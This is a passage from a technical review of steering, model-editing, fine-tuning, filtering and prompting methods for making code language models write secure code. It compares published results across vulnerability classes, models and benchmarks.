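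Wendlinger and colleagues attribute the weaker match with Java to the length of its programs. The secure and insecure Java versions differed by almost 159 characters on average, which leaves more room for unrelated differences. Their comparison of datasets suggests that the choice of examples matters about as much as the language. They built two more Python directions, one from pairs that another language model wrote and one from SafeCoder's training data. In Llama-3.1 at layer 15, the cosine similarities among the three Python directions were between 0.58 and 0.75, no higher than those between some pairs of languages. In StarCoder2 they were all above 0.9.

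Similar directions do not guarantee safer programs, and the published results combine several languages. CodeGuard+ mixes Python with C and C++, and CWEval covers Python, C, C++, Go and JavaScript. The CWEval totals still allow a rough check. If a fifth of the tasks were in Python and steering helped only there, the gain in Python would be five times the overall gain. The table compares that figure with each model's gain on CodeGuard+, in percentage points of the joint rate.

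| Model | Gain on CWEval | Gain needed if only Python improved | Gain on CodeGuard+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 3.3 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, Python alone would have to improve by an implausibly large amount to account for the whole gain, so the direction probably helped in at least one other language. For CodeLlama, Python alone could account for it. The two benchmarks have different tasks and checkers, so this is only a plausibility argument, and we cannot tell from it which other languages improved.

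The repairs are least certain to hold in C. The only detailed figures for a memory-safety class cover CWE-119, where a program reads or writes outside a buffer. After steering, Llama produced about three secure programs in ten on these tasks, compared with nine in ten for SQL injection. Wendlinger and colleagues do not give the rates without steering alongside these, so steering may have helped a little or not at all. Lu and colleagues varied the languages used to derive their cryptographic direction more deliberately, but did not include C.

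Sun and colleagues also checked correctness in other languages, because HumanEval contains only Python exercises. They ran SafeEdit on MultiPL-E, a set of programming exercises in many languages, and averaged the results for C++, JavaScript and TypeScript. At a temperature of 0.4, pass@1 rose in all eight models, for example from 33.9% to 40.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. The further training on general exercises evidently carried over to these languages. MultiPL-E measures only correctness, so these results don't show whether the security edits work in JavaScript or TypeScript.

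### Rebuilding a repair for another model

Researchers can take a repair to a new model by repeating the whole procedure to find that model's own direction, which tests whether the method is general. They can also copy the finished vector, which tests the much stronger claim that both models represent security in the same coordinates.

Yan and Yao repeated DuoSteer on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They sampled new answers from that model, collected 300 same-prompt pairs, 200 mixed pairs and 300 correctness pairs for each class, and reran the head knockouts. The table gives the vulnerability rate (V), the correctness rate (C) and the change in C(1 − V) for both models.

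| Class | Qwen untreated | Qwen with DuoSteer | Change in Qwen | Change in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 path traversal | 28.6 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 78.6 | +6.4 | −5.9 |
| CWE-079 cross-site scripting | 27.5 / 86.3 | 2.0 / 84.3 | +20.1 | +38.4 |
| CWE-094 code injection | 23.5 / 29.4 | 11.8 / 41.2 | +13.8 | +4.7 |
| CWE-295 certificate validation | 19.6 / 72.5 | 19.6 / 78.4 | +4.7 | +17.2 |
| CWE-502 unsafe deserialisation | 35.3 / 45.1 | 11.8 / 49.0 | +14.0 | +73.3 |

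The product rose in all five classes in Qwen, which is good evidence that the method is not specific to Llama. The vulnerability rate fell by 12.7 points on average, about half the 26.1-point drop in Llama, partly because Qwen started with fewer flaws in the classes where DuoSteer works best.

Yan and Yao overstate the similarity between the two models when they write that Qwen's pattern across classes mirrors Llama's "in both direction and ranking". Path traversal improved in one model and got worse in the other, and the rank correlation between the models' gains on the five classes is only 0.6. For unsafe deserialisation, only 49.0% of Qwen's steered answers were correct, against 94.1% of Llama's.

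The product can also hide changes in overlap here. By the same bounds as for Llama, the joint rate in Qwen must have risen for cross-site scripting, from at most 72.5% to at least 82.3%, and cannot have fallen for code injection. In the other three classes it could have risen or fallen. Yan and Yao again chose the settings on the test questions, so the smaller gains may be partly due to chance.

The best settings also differed between the models. For path traversal, Llama did best with strengths of 5 for security and 3 for correctness, and Qwen with 1 for each. A developer who adopts a new model would therefore have to collect pairs, test heads and tune strengths again. SCS-Code is easier to rebuild. It needs 50 existing pairs and one search for the best layer, and Wendlinger and colleagues used a strength of 1 for all six of their models.

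Sandoval's claim is harder to assess because his reduction of up to 74% is a best case. Lu and colleagues' untuned version of Surgical Repair raised the share of secure cryptographic code in all five of their models, but only by 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points. The original can probably do better.

### Moving a finished vector

A vector taken from one model usually has no meaning in an unrelated one. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and StarCoder2-7B has 4,608, so a vector from one does not fit the other. Even when the sizes match, the models may store the same signal in different places. For example, two hypothetical models with two activations each could behave identically while one stores the security signal in its first activation and the other in its second. The vector (1, 0) would repair the first model but change something unrelated in the second.

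Yu and colleagues tested transfer between closely related models, the most favourable case. They computed corrections from Qwen2.5-Coder models and added them to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size and structure. The table also shows the results of reversing the corrections to make the code less secure.

| Instruct model | Security ratio, untreated | With Coder corrections | With reversed corrections | HumanEval pass@1 |
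|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 75.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 54.0 → 54.7 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 69.6 → 65.8 |
| 14B | 63.6 | 58.2 | 53.5 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

Only the 3B result gives much support to the claim in the study's introduction that the vectors "often *transfer* across models". At 7B, the security ratio barely moved and the model solved about six fewer of the 164 HumanEval exercises. The same kind of correction had raised the security ratio by 7.5 points in the Coder model it came from. At 14B, both the corrections and their reversed versions made the code less secure, so much of their effect there probably came from disturbing the model in general.

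Even the 3B result is doubtful. This type of correction lowered the security ratio by half a point in the 3B Coder model. It would be odd for a vector to work better in a related model than in the one it was built from, and a difference of two or three points may be only noise. Yu and colleagues did not compare the transferred corrections with ones built from the Instruct models' own activations, so it is unknown how much worse, if at all, the transferred ones perform. Building a direction takes little computing, so there is not much reason to reuse one from another model.

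### Large models, whole repositories and agents

Wendlinger, Lu, Yu, Yan and their colleagues steered models with at most 16 billion parameters. The largest, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its weights for each token. Sun and colleagues edited models with at most 8 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a test of such a repair on a model above 30 billion parameters.

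Wendlinger and colleagues are confident that their results extend to larger models, because other researchers have found similar concepts in models of very different sizes. In partial support, Wiryadi's probes found a security signal in models of up to 33 billion parameters, and Sternfeld and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from activations in models of up to 70 billion. But finding a readable signal does not always lead to a working repair, as the attention heads in Llama showed. Yan and Yao are more cautious and leave open whether the causal heads they found have counterparts at 70 or 405 billion parameters.

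Only the middle one of Yu and colleagues' three model sizes gained much, so one cannot extrapolate a trend from their results. Only the developer could try such edits on a closed flagship model, because the public interfaces do not give access to the activations.

The tasks are also small. Sun and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, and Wendlinger and colleagues limited theirs to 400, which is enough for a function or two. Yan and Yao point out that coding assistants often work with a much larger context, including files from the repository, retrieved snippets and several rounds of editing.

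A long context could weaken a repair because frontier agents tend to copy flaws from the code around them. A steering strength tuned on short prompts might not overcome dozens of insecure examples in the same project. Long contexts could also be a problem for SCS-Code because it adds its vector to every token. In a 100,000-token prompt, attention heads would read from 100,000 shifted positions, and nobody has measured how that affects the model's understanding of the project.

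Results for prompting suggest that repository-based tasks are difficult. The trade publication SecurityBrief reported on a study in which an instruction to follow security best practice improved results on these tasks by only 1 to 8 percentage points. In several cases the model described the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote a vulnerable version. Steering is supposed to correct this kind of failure, but the steering studies have not tested it on such tasks.

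The risk of a security flaw accumulates when an agent makes many edits. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes 20 security-relevant edits in a session and that each has a 10% chance of introducing a flaw. If the edits are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is 88%. A repair that halves the rate for each edit lowers this only to 64%. If steering also adds a 2% chance of breaking the code at each edit, the chance of at least one break in the session is 33%. An agent that runs its tests would catch many of these breaks, but ordinary tests rarely catch security flaws.

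## Whether repairs reach vulnerability classes they were not built from

MITRE's list contains hundreds of vulnerability classes, and the examples used to build any one repair cover only a few. Yan and Yao collected pairs for five classes, and Yu and colleagues used pairs from nine. Pairs from a handful of classes should be enough if models have a single direction for secure code in general. If every class needs its own repair direction, researchers have to collect pairs and tune settings for each one, and developers get no help with classes nobody has covered.

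The truth could also lie in between. Suppose researchers compute a repair direction for each class k and scale it to length 1. Each direction might then be a sum

u_k = g + s_k

where g is a part common to all classes and s_k is specific to class k. If the specific parts are at right angles to g and to each other, the cosine between the directions of any two classes j and k is

u_j · u_k = |g|²

A cosine of 1 would mean that all classes share one direction, and a cosine of 0 would mean that their directions are orthogonal. A cosine of 0.11 would make g 0.33 times as long as each direction.

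### What a fair test has to leave out

To test whether a repair reaches a new vulnerability class, researchers have to keep that class out of every decision, including which pairs they use to build the direction. They should also choose the layer, attention heads and steering strength without it, because settings tuned on a class can favour it even if its pairs played no part in the direction. They then need to compare the joint rate on the held-out class with the rate for the same repair built with the class included, to see how much of the gain remains.

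The held-out class should also be a different kind of vulnerability from the classes used to build the repair. CWE-119 covers both reading and writing outside a buffer, CWE-125 covers only out-of-bounds reads, and CWE-787 covers only out-of-bounds writes, so a repair built from CWE-125 and CWE-787 already draws on most of what CWE-119 covers. *RESCUE* (2025), which looks up security guidelines and adds them to the prompt, improved results on CodeGuard+ by an average of 3.9 points for classes its stored knowledge did not cover. The study partly attributes this gain to similar patterns among related classes, such as the variants of buffer overflow.

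The two most direct tests of transfer are by Lu and colleagues for steering and by Sun and colleagues for model editing, and each meets some of these conditions.

### Leaving out one cryptographic mistake at a time

Lu and colleagues computed 40 repair directions for each model, covering ten cryptographic mistakes in four languages. Directions for the same mistake were similar, with average cosines of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes.

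They also checked whether they could tell from a direction which mistake it repairs. For each language, they averaged the directions from the other three languages into one reference per mistake, then matched each of the language's ten directions to the closest reference. The match was correct for 38 to 40 of the 40 directions in every model. All six mismatches involved the choice of random-number generator. The kind of mistake accounted for 64% to 72% of the variation among the 40 directions, and the language for about 5%.

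CrypSteer, which adds one direction for all ten mistakes, raised the share of secure outputs by 5.3 to 15.0 points, even though these cosines imply a common part of length only 0.31 to 0.36 in the simple model above.

That gain alone is weak evidence of a general direction. If ten directions have nothing in common, their average still has a cosine of 0.32 with each of them, simply because each contributed a tenth of it. In general, if all ten have the same cosine c with one another, then

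cosine of the average with a direction it includes = √((1 + 9c) / 10)

cosine of the average of nine with the tenth = 3c / √(1 + 8c)

For c = 0.11, the first formula gives 0.45 and the second, which leaves one class out, gives 0.24. For c = 0, they give 0.32 and 0, so only the second formula makes it clear when classes are unrelated.

Lu and colleagues built the direction from 70% of their original programs and compared it with the repairs in the other 30%. Between 89% and 98% of these repairs had a positive cosine with it, and the average cosine was 0.32 to 0.34. But the held-out programs contained the same ten mistakes, so this check doesn't test whether the direction applies to other mistakes. An average cosine of that size is also possible when the repairs have little in common.

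The exclusion tests are more informative. For each mistake, the researchers rebuilt the direction from the other nine and used it to steer the model on prompts targeting the excluded mistake. They did the same for each language and for each combination of mistake and language. The table gives the percentage-point gain over the unsteered model, first for secure outputs and then for outputs that are both secure and structurally valid.

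| Model | Nothing left out | Language left out | Mistake left out | Both left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0 / 9.7 | 15.0 / 9.8 | 13.2 / 8.6 | 13.4 / 9.1 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 10.4 / 5.2 | 9.5 / 5.1 | 8.3 / 4.4 | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 / 5.7 | 11.4 / 6.0 | 10.2 / 5.7 | 9.9 / 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.3 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 1.8 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.9 / 5.0 | 5.1 / 2.8 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 6.7 / 4.6 |

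When the direction was built without the target mistake, it kept 73% to 95% of its security gain. The result was weakest for Qwen2.5-Coder, where even the full direction's joint gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Leaving a mistake out reduced the gain by a quarter at most, although in the simple model it lowers the cosine with that mistake's repair by almost half, from 0.45 to 0.24. The 40 specialised directions, which align more closely with their own mistakes' repairs, also brought no advantage. Their joint rate was slightly lower than the shared direction's in all five models, although the difference was significant only in Llama.

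One possible reason is that the pairs are finished programs. Much of the difference between a program with SHA-1 and one with SHA-256 reflects a choice already in the text. That part of the difference helps to identify the mistake, but it doesn't necessarily lead a model to make the choice. The small common part may have more influence on the choice.

The results varied across the ten mistakes. With the full direction, the share of secure outputs rose in 48 of the 50 combinations of model and mistake, while the joint rate rose in 41 and fell in eight. Averaged over the five models, the security gain was largest for two numerical settings, the number of rounds used to turn a password into a key (14.4 points) and the length of RSA keys (13.7), and smallest for the choice of random-number generator (3.1). The gain for rounds may be slightly overstated, because the checker accepts 1,000 rounds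 as secure while the secure programs in the pairs use 100,000.

The exclusion results are limited evidence that repairs transfer to new vulnerability classes. All ten mistakes are cryptographic, so the tests can't show whether the direction would help against SQL injection or path traversal. Some of the mistakes are also closely related. Repairing a weak message authentication code, which lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a message, means replacing MD5 with SHA-256 inside it. When the researchers left out that mistake, the remaining pairs still included 1,200 original programs in which SHA-256 replaces SHA-1, and the directions for the two repairs are noticeably aligned. Three other mistakes occur in programs that derive a key from a password, so leaving out one still leaves pairs about the same task. A harder test would leave out a whole family of related mistakes.

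Lu and colleagues also chose the layer and steering strength using all ten mistakes. This probably helped only slightly, since the relationships between the directions hardly differ across layers and the same strength applies to every mistake.

### Seventeen unseen classes after editing

Sun and colleagues tested transfer across much more varied classes. Their 710 edits cover nine classes, and they measured the security ratio on 29 prompts from 17 others, including unsafe deserialisation, code injection, log injection and passwords written into the code (CWE-798). No CodeQL rule applies to both groups. Although the groups share no CWE numbers, they are not fully separate, because the 17 classes include CWE-119.

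The untreated models had an average security ratio of 55.0% on the unseen classes, compared with 70.6% on the edited classes. This left more room to improve on the unseen classes, but two of the three editing methods gained less there. DINM gained an average of 7.5 points on the edited classes and 3.5 on the unseen ones, while UltraEdit gained 4.5 and 3.5. DEFER\* lost 0.4 points on the edited classes and 1.8 on the unseen ones. CoSec gained more on the unseen classes, with 2.5 points compared with 0.6 on the edited ones.

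Sun and colleagues conclude that some of the security knowledge added by editing can carry over to vulnerability classes that were not edited. They suggest that DINM's updates capture broader security concepts, while UltraEdit's may be tied to the contexts it edited. Comparing their security results with their HumanEval scores suggests a less encouraging explanation. The table gives changes in percentage points from the untreated model, averaged over three temperatures.

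| Model | DINM, unseen security ratio | DINM, HumanEval pass@1 | UltraEdit, unseen security ratio | UltraEdit, HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 | −16.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +7.4 | −16.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +0.8 | −2.2 | +7.6 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.0 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| CodeGen-6B | +0.2 | −5.0 | +15.5 | −9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +4.5 | −8.4 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

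UltraEdit improved security on unseen vulnerability classes only in the two models whose coding ability it damaged. In the other four, it barely changed either security on those classes or coding ability. DINM's two largest gains also came in the models that lost the most correctness. The most extreme case is CodeGen at a temperature of 0.8, where UltraEdit raised the unseen security ratio from 54.9% to 78.9% while pass@1 fell to 2.5%.

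Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the programs for the unseen classes worked. Because broken programs can count as secure, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain is real. UltraEdit's formula would predict its lack of effect in the other four models, because the activations from an unfamiliar kind of program should overlap little with those stored for the edits.

The follow-up method, SafeEdit, did not clearly add to the evidence for transfer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average security ratio on the unseen classes was 49.3% untreated, 48.8% after UltraEdit and 54.8% after SafeEdit. UltraEdit's edits had no transferable effect in this model, so the improvement after SafeEdit more likely came from the general programming exercises that SafeEdit trains on. Sun and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that SafeEdit preserves the transferable effect of the edits. In Llama-3.1-8B,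 all three figures were between 53.6% and 54.3%.

### One vector per class or one for all

The main example of a single direction used outside cryptography is SCS-Code, by Wendlinger and colleagues. Even if spread evenly, its 50 pairs would provide only one or two for each of the 34 classes in CodeGuard+, so the rise in the joint rate in all six models probably comes partly from a general signal. The results were uneven, though, and in Llama they ranged from frequent success on SQL injection to none on log injection. The overall rise also doesn't show how much of the gain came from classes that the pairs left out.

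Melo and colleagues' results on C programs offer some support for a general direction, but only for reading code. The direction from fixed to flawed programs ranked a similar share of pairs correctly in three separate datasets. How far each pair followed the direction was also strongly correlated across models from different developers (0.92 on average). The result therefore depends mostly on the patch rather than the model, so the models may only be responding to the same surface feature, such as an added check.

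It is largely unknown whether methods that build a separate vector for each vulnerability class transfer to other classes. Sandoval reports no results for a Surgical Repair vector applied to a class other than its own. Yan and Yao built separate directions for their classes, and Lu and colleagues write that transfer between vulnerabilities remains unclear in that work. The Mixture of Corrections has nine probes and would act on a tenth class only if one of them gave a false positive.

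A developer could try to cover many classes by adding all their vectors together, but the simple model suggests why they might interfere with one another. The sum of ten vectors of length 1, each pair with a cosine of 0.11, has a length of

√(10 + 90 × 0.11) = 4.5

Adding the sum of the ten class vectors would move the activations only 2.0 units along any one class's direction and 4.0 units at right angles to it. In CrypSteer's tests, doubling the strength lowered the joint rate in four of five models, so a sum 4.5 times as long as a single vector would probably do serious damage. Scaling the sum back to length 1 limits the damage, but the result points in the same direction as the average of the ten vectors. Adding many class vectors at a safe total strength is therefore the same as steering with one shared direction. Only gating can apply one class's vector at full strength without adding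 the others.

Lu and colleagues did look at how repairs combine within one program, though by reading activations and not by steering. For each language they wrote a program with ten cryptographic operations, one for each mistake, and produced all 1,024 combinations of secure and insecure choices. They measured how far each version lay along the shared direction. From the version with all ten mistakes and the ten versions with a single repair, they then predicted the position p of the other 1,013:

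p(several repairs) = p(no repairs) + the sum of the changes from each single repair

If repairing the hash function moves the program 0.3 units along the direction and repairing the key moves it 0.2, both together should move it 0.5. The usual measure of such predictions is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors / sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions. The median over the 20 combinations of model and language was 0.968. CodeGemma did worse than the others, with 0.62 for TypeScript and 0.77 for Java.

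The repairs have nearly additive effects on the model's representation of a finished program. This is probably due in part to the set-up, since each operation has its own lines and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole program. Such an average will be close to additive unless one repair changes how the model represents the others. The test provides little evidence about whether steering can prevent two mistakes at once. Each generation prompt targeted one kind of mistake, and nobody has reported how often steering leads the model to get every choice right in a program with several risky ones.

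### Why some classes resist

Yan and Yao compare classes in the most detail. They used the same procedure to find directions in every class, so differences in the results are easier to attribute to the classes. The table gives the change in the vulnerability rate, in percentage points, when they steered with the security direction alone. The pair counts are for Llama, and the typical fixes come from their labels for those pairs.

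| Class | Typical fix | Pairs | Llama, whole layer | Llama, causal heads | Qwen2.5-Coder, causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | Replace a function | 400 | −25.5 | −45.1 | −17.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | Add a check | 1,723 | −31.4 | −37.3 | −27.5 |
| Code injection | Replace a function | 400 | 0.0 | −17.7 | −7.8 |
| Path traversal | Unclear | 1,344 | −4.3 | −5.8 | −2.9 |
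| Certificate validation | Unclear | 393 | −3.9 | +1.9 | 0.0 |

The classes rank almost identically in the two models when researchers steer the causal heads, which suggests that the differences have more to do with the classes than with either model. The number of pairs doesn't explain the differences, since path traversal had more than three times as many as unsafe deserialisation and gained far less.

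Llama gave almost no flagged answers on certificate validation, so steering had little to reduce. Qwen is a better test because it gave ten flagged answers without steering, and it still gave ten with it. Steering therefore seems not to work on this class even when there are flagged answers to fix.

Yan and Yao's main explanation is that steering works better when most pairs share one kind of fix. If half the secure programs in a class check the input, some rename the file and others avoid the file system altogether, the differences between secure and insecure programs point in several directions, so their average is short and doesn't clearly represent any one fix. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, because it rests on only five classes.

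Yan and Yao explain path traversal separately, saying that its security direction has little causal influence on what the model writes. This describes the failure more than it explains it, since the evidence for weak influence is largely that steering along the direction didn't work. They explain the gains in other classes by the angle between the security and correctness directions, but that doesn't explain the failure either. Path traversal had the most negative cosine of the five classes (−0.20), but adding the correctness direction slightly raised its vulnerability rate.

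The kind of fix a vulnerability class needs may help predict whether a repair will reach it. Unsafe deserialisation usually involves a single function, which a model can replace with a safe one using little information about the rest of the program. Preventing cross-site scripting takes an extra step, but that step is much the same wherever user input enters a page. A fix for path traversal depends on the particular application, because the code must identify which folder the visitor may read, resolve any `..` in the requested path, and then check that the result is inside that folder. The check `path.startswith("/srv/files")` is inadequate because it also accepts `/srv/files_private/keys.txt`.

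Steering can make a model more likely to begin a check, but the model has to work out the contents of that check from the context. This would explain why a fixed direction does well on function replacements and routine checks and badly on path traversal. Buffer errors in C should also be difficult, because the right limit depends on how much memory the program reserved, often many lines earlier. Passwords written into the code may be another example, because the repaired program has to get the password from somewhere else, such as the user or the environment. In four of the five models that Lu and colleagues steered, these passwords had the lowest share of secure outputs of any mistake, between 20% and 49%.

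Mistakes with simple fixes can also be hard to correct. Switching from a general random-number generator to a cryptographic one only requires replacing a function, yet it had the smallest gain in CrypSteer's tests. Lu and colleagues point out that avoiding this mistake requires the model to choose a cryptographic library, while the other nine concern how to use one.

Log injection is the clearest case of a simple fix that steering did not produce. Removing line breaks from a message takes one short expression and no knowledge of the application, but models almost never write it. This may itself be the obstacle. Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of writing the secure version by a fixed factor:

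new odds = old odds × e^δ

In an invented example with δ = 2, a model that writes the fix 30% of the time would write it 76% of the time, while a model that writes it 0.1% of the time would write it only 0.7% of the time. The same steering could therefore greatly improve one vulnerability class and barely change another. Stronger steering might eventually produce the rare fix, while breaking more programs. Training or editing with examples of the fix would probably work better for such classes.

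## Comparison with fine-tuning, data filtering, prompting and constrained decoding

Researchers had other ways to make models write safer code before most of the work on steering and editing appeared. They trained models on security examples, proposed cleaning the training data, added security instructions to prompts and controlled which tokens a model could write. None of these methods requires finding a repair direction, so steering and editing are only worth using if they work better, use fewer resources, or improve results when combined with the older methods.

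### Training on security examples

SVEN trains prefixes, which are short series of vectors that the model processes as if they came from tokens in front of the prompt. According to *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, SVEN learned these prefixes from about 1,600 examples, and its reported gains apply only to the languages, vulnerability classes and detectors in its tests.

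SafeCoder, its successor from 2024, changes the weights. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes how it mixes security examples into instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each example has a secure and an insecure version, and only the tokens that differ between them count:

loss(secure version) = −[sum of log P(token) over the differing tokens]

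loss(insecure version) = −[sum of log(1 − P(token)) over the differing tokens]

Suppose in the unsubscribe task the model gives the quotation mark after `WHERE email =` a probability of 80%. That token adds −log(0.2) = 1.61 to the loss for the insecure version. If training lowers the probability to 10%, the token adds only 0.11.

Leaving the insecure examples out of the method reduced security by 5.1% for StarCoder-1B and by 10.6% for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. A version trained only on SVEN's data did poorly on vulnerability classes missing from that data, so security training, like model editing, seems to have trouble with unfamiliar classes.

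Localized preference optimization, which SecVecCoder borrows, also concentrates on the tokens that differ between secure and insecure programs. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* applies it to DiSCo, a dataset of paired secure and insecure programs written by frontier models, with explanations of each flaw and its fix. The model being trained first learns to write the explanation followed by the secure program. Preference training then teaches it to favour that answer over the insecure one. Standard preference methods such as SimPO were ineffective because they compare whole programs, and a secure program often differs from its insecure version in only a few tokens. The study reports that training with the localized method led to substantially fewer insecure programs and better code overall.

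### Removing insecure code from the training data

Models learn from public repositories, which contain many vulnerable programs, so an obvious remedy is to remove those programs before training. *TOSSS* (2026), which presents a security benchmark built from disclosed vulnerabilities, notes that filtering at scale is difficult. It suggests training only on up-to-date versions of open-source projects, which leave out flaws developers have already fixed.

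Few experiments have isolated the effect of such filtering. Some production pipelines combine filters for licences, duplicates, personal data and malware, but *Bridging Generation and Training* notes that the best-documented one does not measure each filter's contribution.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran the most direct test. They took 113,811 Python functions and removed the 6,965 (about 6%) that the static analyser Bandit flagged. They trained one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on all the functions and another on the filtered set. Each copy answered each of five prompts about risky tasks three times, but the three answers were always identical, so the experiment has only five distinct results per model.

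Most of those results were unusable. On three of the prompts, including one that asked for a function to run a shell command, neither model wrote coherent code. The clearest difference was on the prompt about looking up a user in a database. The unfiltered model joined the username into the query as text. The filtered model used placeholders but repeated the condition on the username many times, so its query also needed correcting. According to the abstract, filtering led to fewer security issues at comparable correctness, but Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak in their discussion, which is a fairer description.

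*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) studied code quality in general, in a much larger experiment. It used the static analyser Semgrep to check 4.4 million Python functions and found problems in 4.98% of them, with security problems in about 1% of all the functions. It then fine-tuned one DeepSeek-Coder model on the full set and another on a set without the functions that had any of these problems or syntax errors. The two models solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval exercises, a difference well within chance, so removing about 6% of the data did no measurable harm to correctness.

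A more basic limit of filtering is that it can remove only the flaws its analyser detects, and static analysers miss many. Filtering also does not make rare fixes more common. If most public code writes visitors' messages to a log without removing line breaks, and the analyser does not flag the omission, a model trained on the filtered code will learn to omit that step too. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, the filter applied only to the fine-tuning data, and the model had already learned from unfiltered code during its original training.

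### Hints, constraints and helper models

The easiest intervention is to ask for secure code in the prompt, either with a general reminder or with a list of specific mistakes to avoid. Yan and Yao tested prompts with a separate list for each vulnerability class. Developers need to know which class is relevant to use either these prompts or Yan and Yao's steering method.

Constrained decoding, which Fu and colleagues applied to secure code, controls the tokens directly. Developers write down phrases that a secure program should contain and phrases that it must not contain. To enforce a ban, the software adjusts the model's probabilities before each choice:

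new P(token) = 0, if the token would complete a forbidden phrase

new P(token) = P(token) / (total probability of the allowed tokens), otherwise

Required phrases are harder to enforce because they may belong much later in the program. The software therefore keeps several unfinished versions of the program at once and favours those that already meet more of the requirements.

For the unsubscribe task, a developer might require a question mark in the query and forbid `+ email`. This rules out the most obvious injectable ending, but a model could still insert the address with Python's `format` function. Someone also has to write the constraints for each kind of task. When Wendlinger and colleagues steered a model towards insecure code under constrained decoding, the software returned no code at all if the required phrases were missing from the result.

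CoSec replaces the written rules with a second model. Researchers train this small helper on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions to distinguish secure from insecure next tokens. Both models process the text, and a gating rule determines when the helper's output shifts the main model's probabilities. CoSec resembles gated steering, except that it acts on the final probabilities and gets its security signal from a different model. Sun and colleagues argue that relying on the helper limits CoSec, because a model with 350 million parameters may not recognise flaws that depend on a complicated context.

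### DuoSteer against fine-tuning and hints

Yan and Yao compared DuoSteer with fine-tuning and with their lists of hints on the same 274 questions. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's vulnerability rate followed by its correctness rate, in percent.

| Class | Untreated | Fine-tuned | Hints | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-022 path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
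| CWE-079 cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| CWE-094 code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| CWE-295 certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| CWE-502 unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the vulnerability rate in three classes and raised it in two, by 15.7 points for cross-site scripting and 13.7 for certificate validation. It also lowered correctness in four of the five classes. Hints reduced vulnerabilities more than DuoSteer did for path traversal and code injection, but they lowered correctness in every class. Correctness fell most in unsafe deserialisation, where only 8 of 51 programs were still correct. The product of correctness and the non-vulnerable share fell below the untreated model's in four classes,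 though Yan and Yao report three in their text.

Hints worked very well against cross-site scripting. By the earlier bounds, the joint rate with hints was between 70.6% and 84.3%, compared with at most 45.1% for the untreated model. DuoSteer's joint rate was between 78.4% and 82.3%, so listing pitfalls in the prompt may have worked as well as steering for this class of vulnerability. Hints may succeed here because the fix is a routine extra step that a model can add when prompted.

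The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because several features of the training set-up probably made it a weak baseline. Yan and Yao took 5,000 programs that the model itself had written, 1,000 per class, all rated secure and correct. They trained all the model's weights on 4,750 of them for a single pass of about 150 updates, which took 18 minutes.

It had no insecure examples, which were useful in SafeCoder's experiments, and it gave every token of a program equal weight. If four tokens in a 200-token program decide whether it is secure, they make up only 2% of the tokens in the training objective, and the rest train the model to imitate its own style. SafeCoder and localized preference optimization were designed largely to correct this imbalance.

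The comparison also favoured DuoSteer because Yan and Yao tuned its settings separately for each class, using the test questions, while the fine-tuned model had to handle all five classes with one set of weights. They report only one training configuration for the fine-tuned model. However, the fine-tuned model does not need a label for each prompt's class.

The lack of insecure examples cannot fully explain these results. Leaving them out reduced SafeCoder's security by 5% to 11%, whereas this training made two classes worse than no training at all. The model also went from 25.5% to 2.0% correct on code injection, which is odd for a model trained only on correct programs. Something in the data or the training settings probably went wrong. The 70.6% vulnerability rate for cross-site scripting therefore reflects a quick fine-tuning run that turned out badly, and is not a good estimate of what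 careful fine-tuning would achieve. SecVecCoder's results suggest that careful fine-tuning can do much better, since training on secure examples alone raised the joint rate in five of its six models.

### SCS-Code against its rivals

Wendlinger and colleagues compared steering with SafeCoder models released by their developers, Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding, and a comment emphasising security at the start of the code. The table gives pass@1 followed by the joint rate on CodeGuard+. The figures for steered Mistral come from the study's main steering results, because those in the comparison itself are probably a copying error.

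| Model | Untreated | Rival method | Rival alone | SCS-Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
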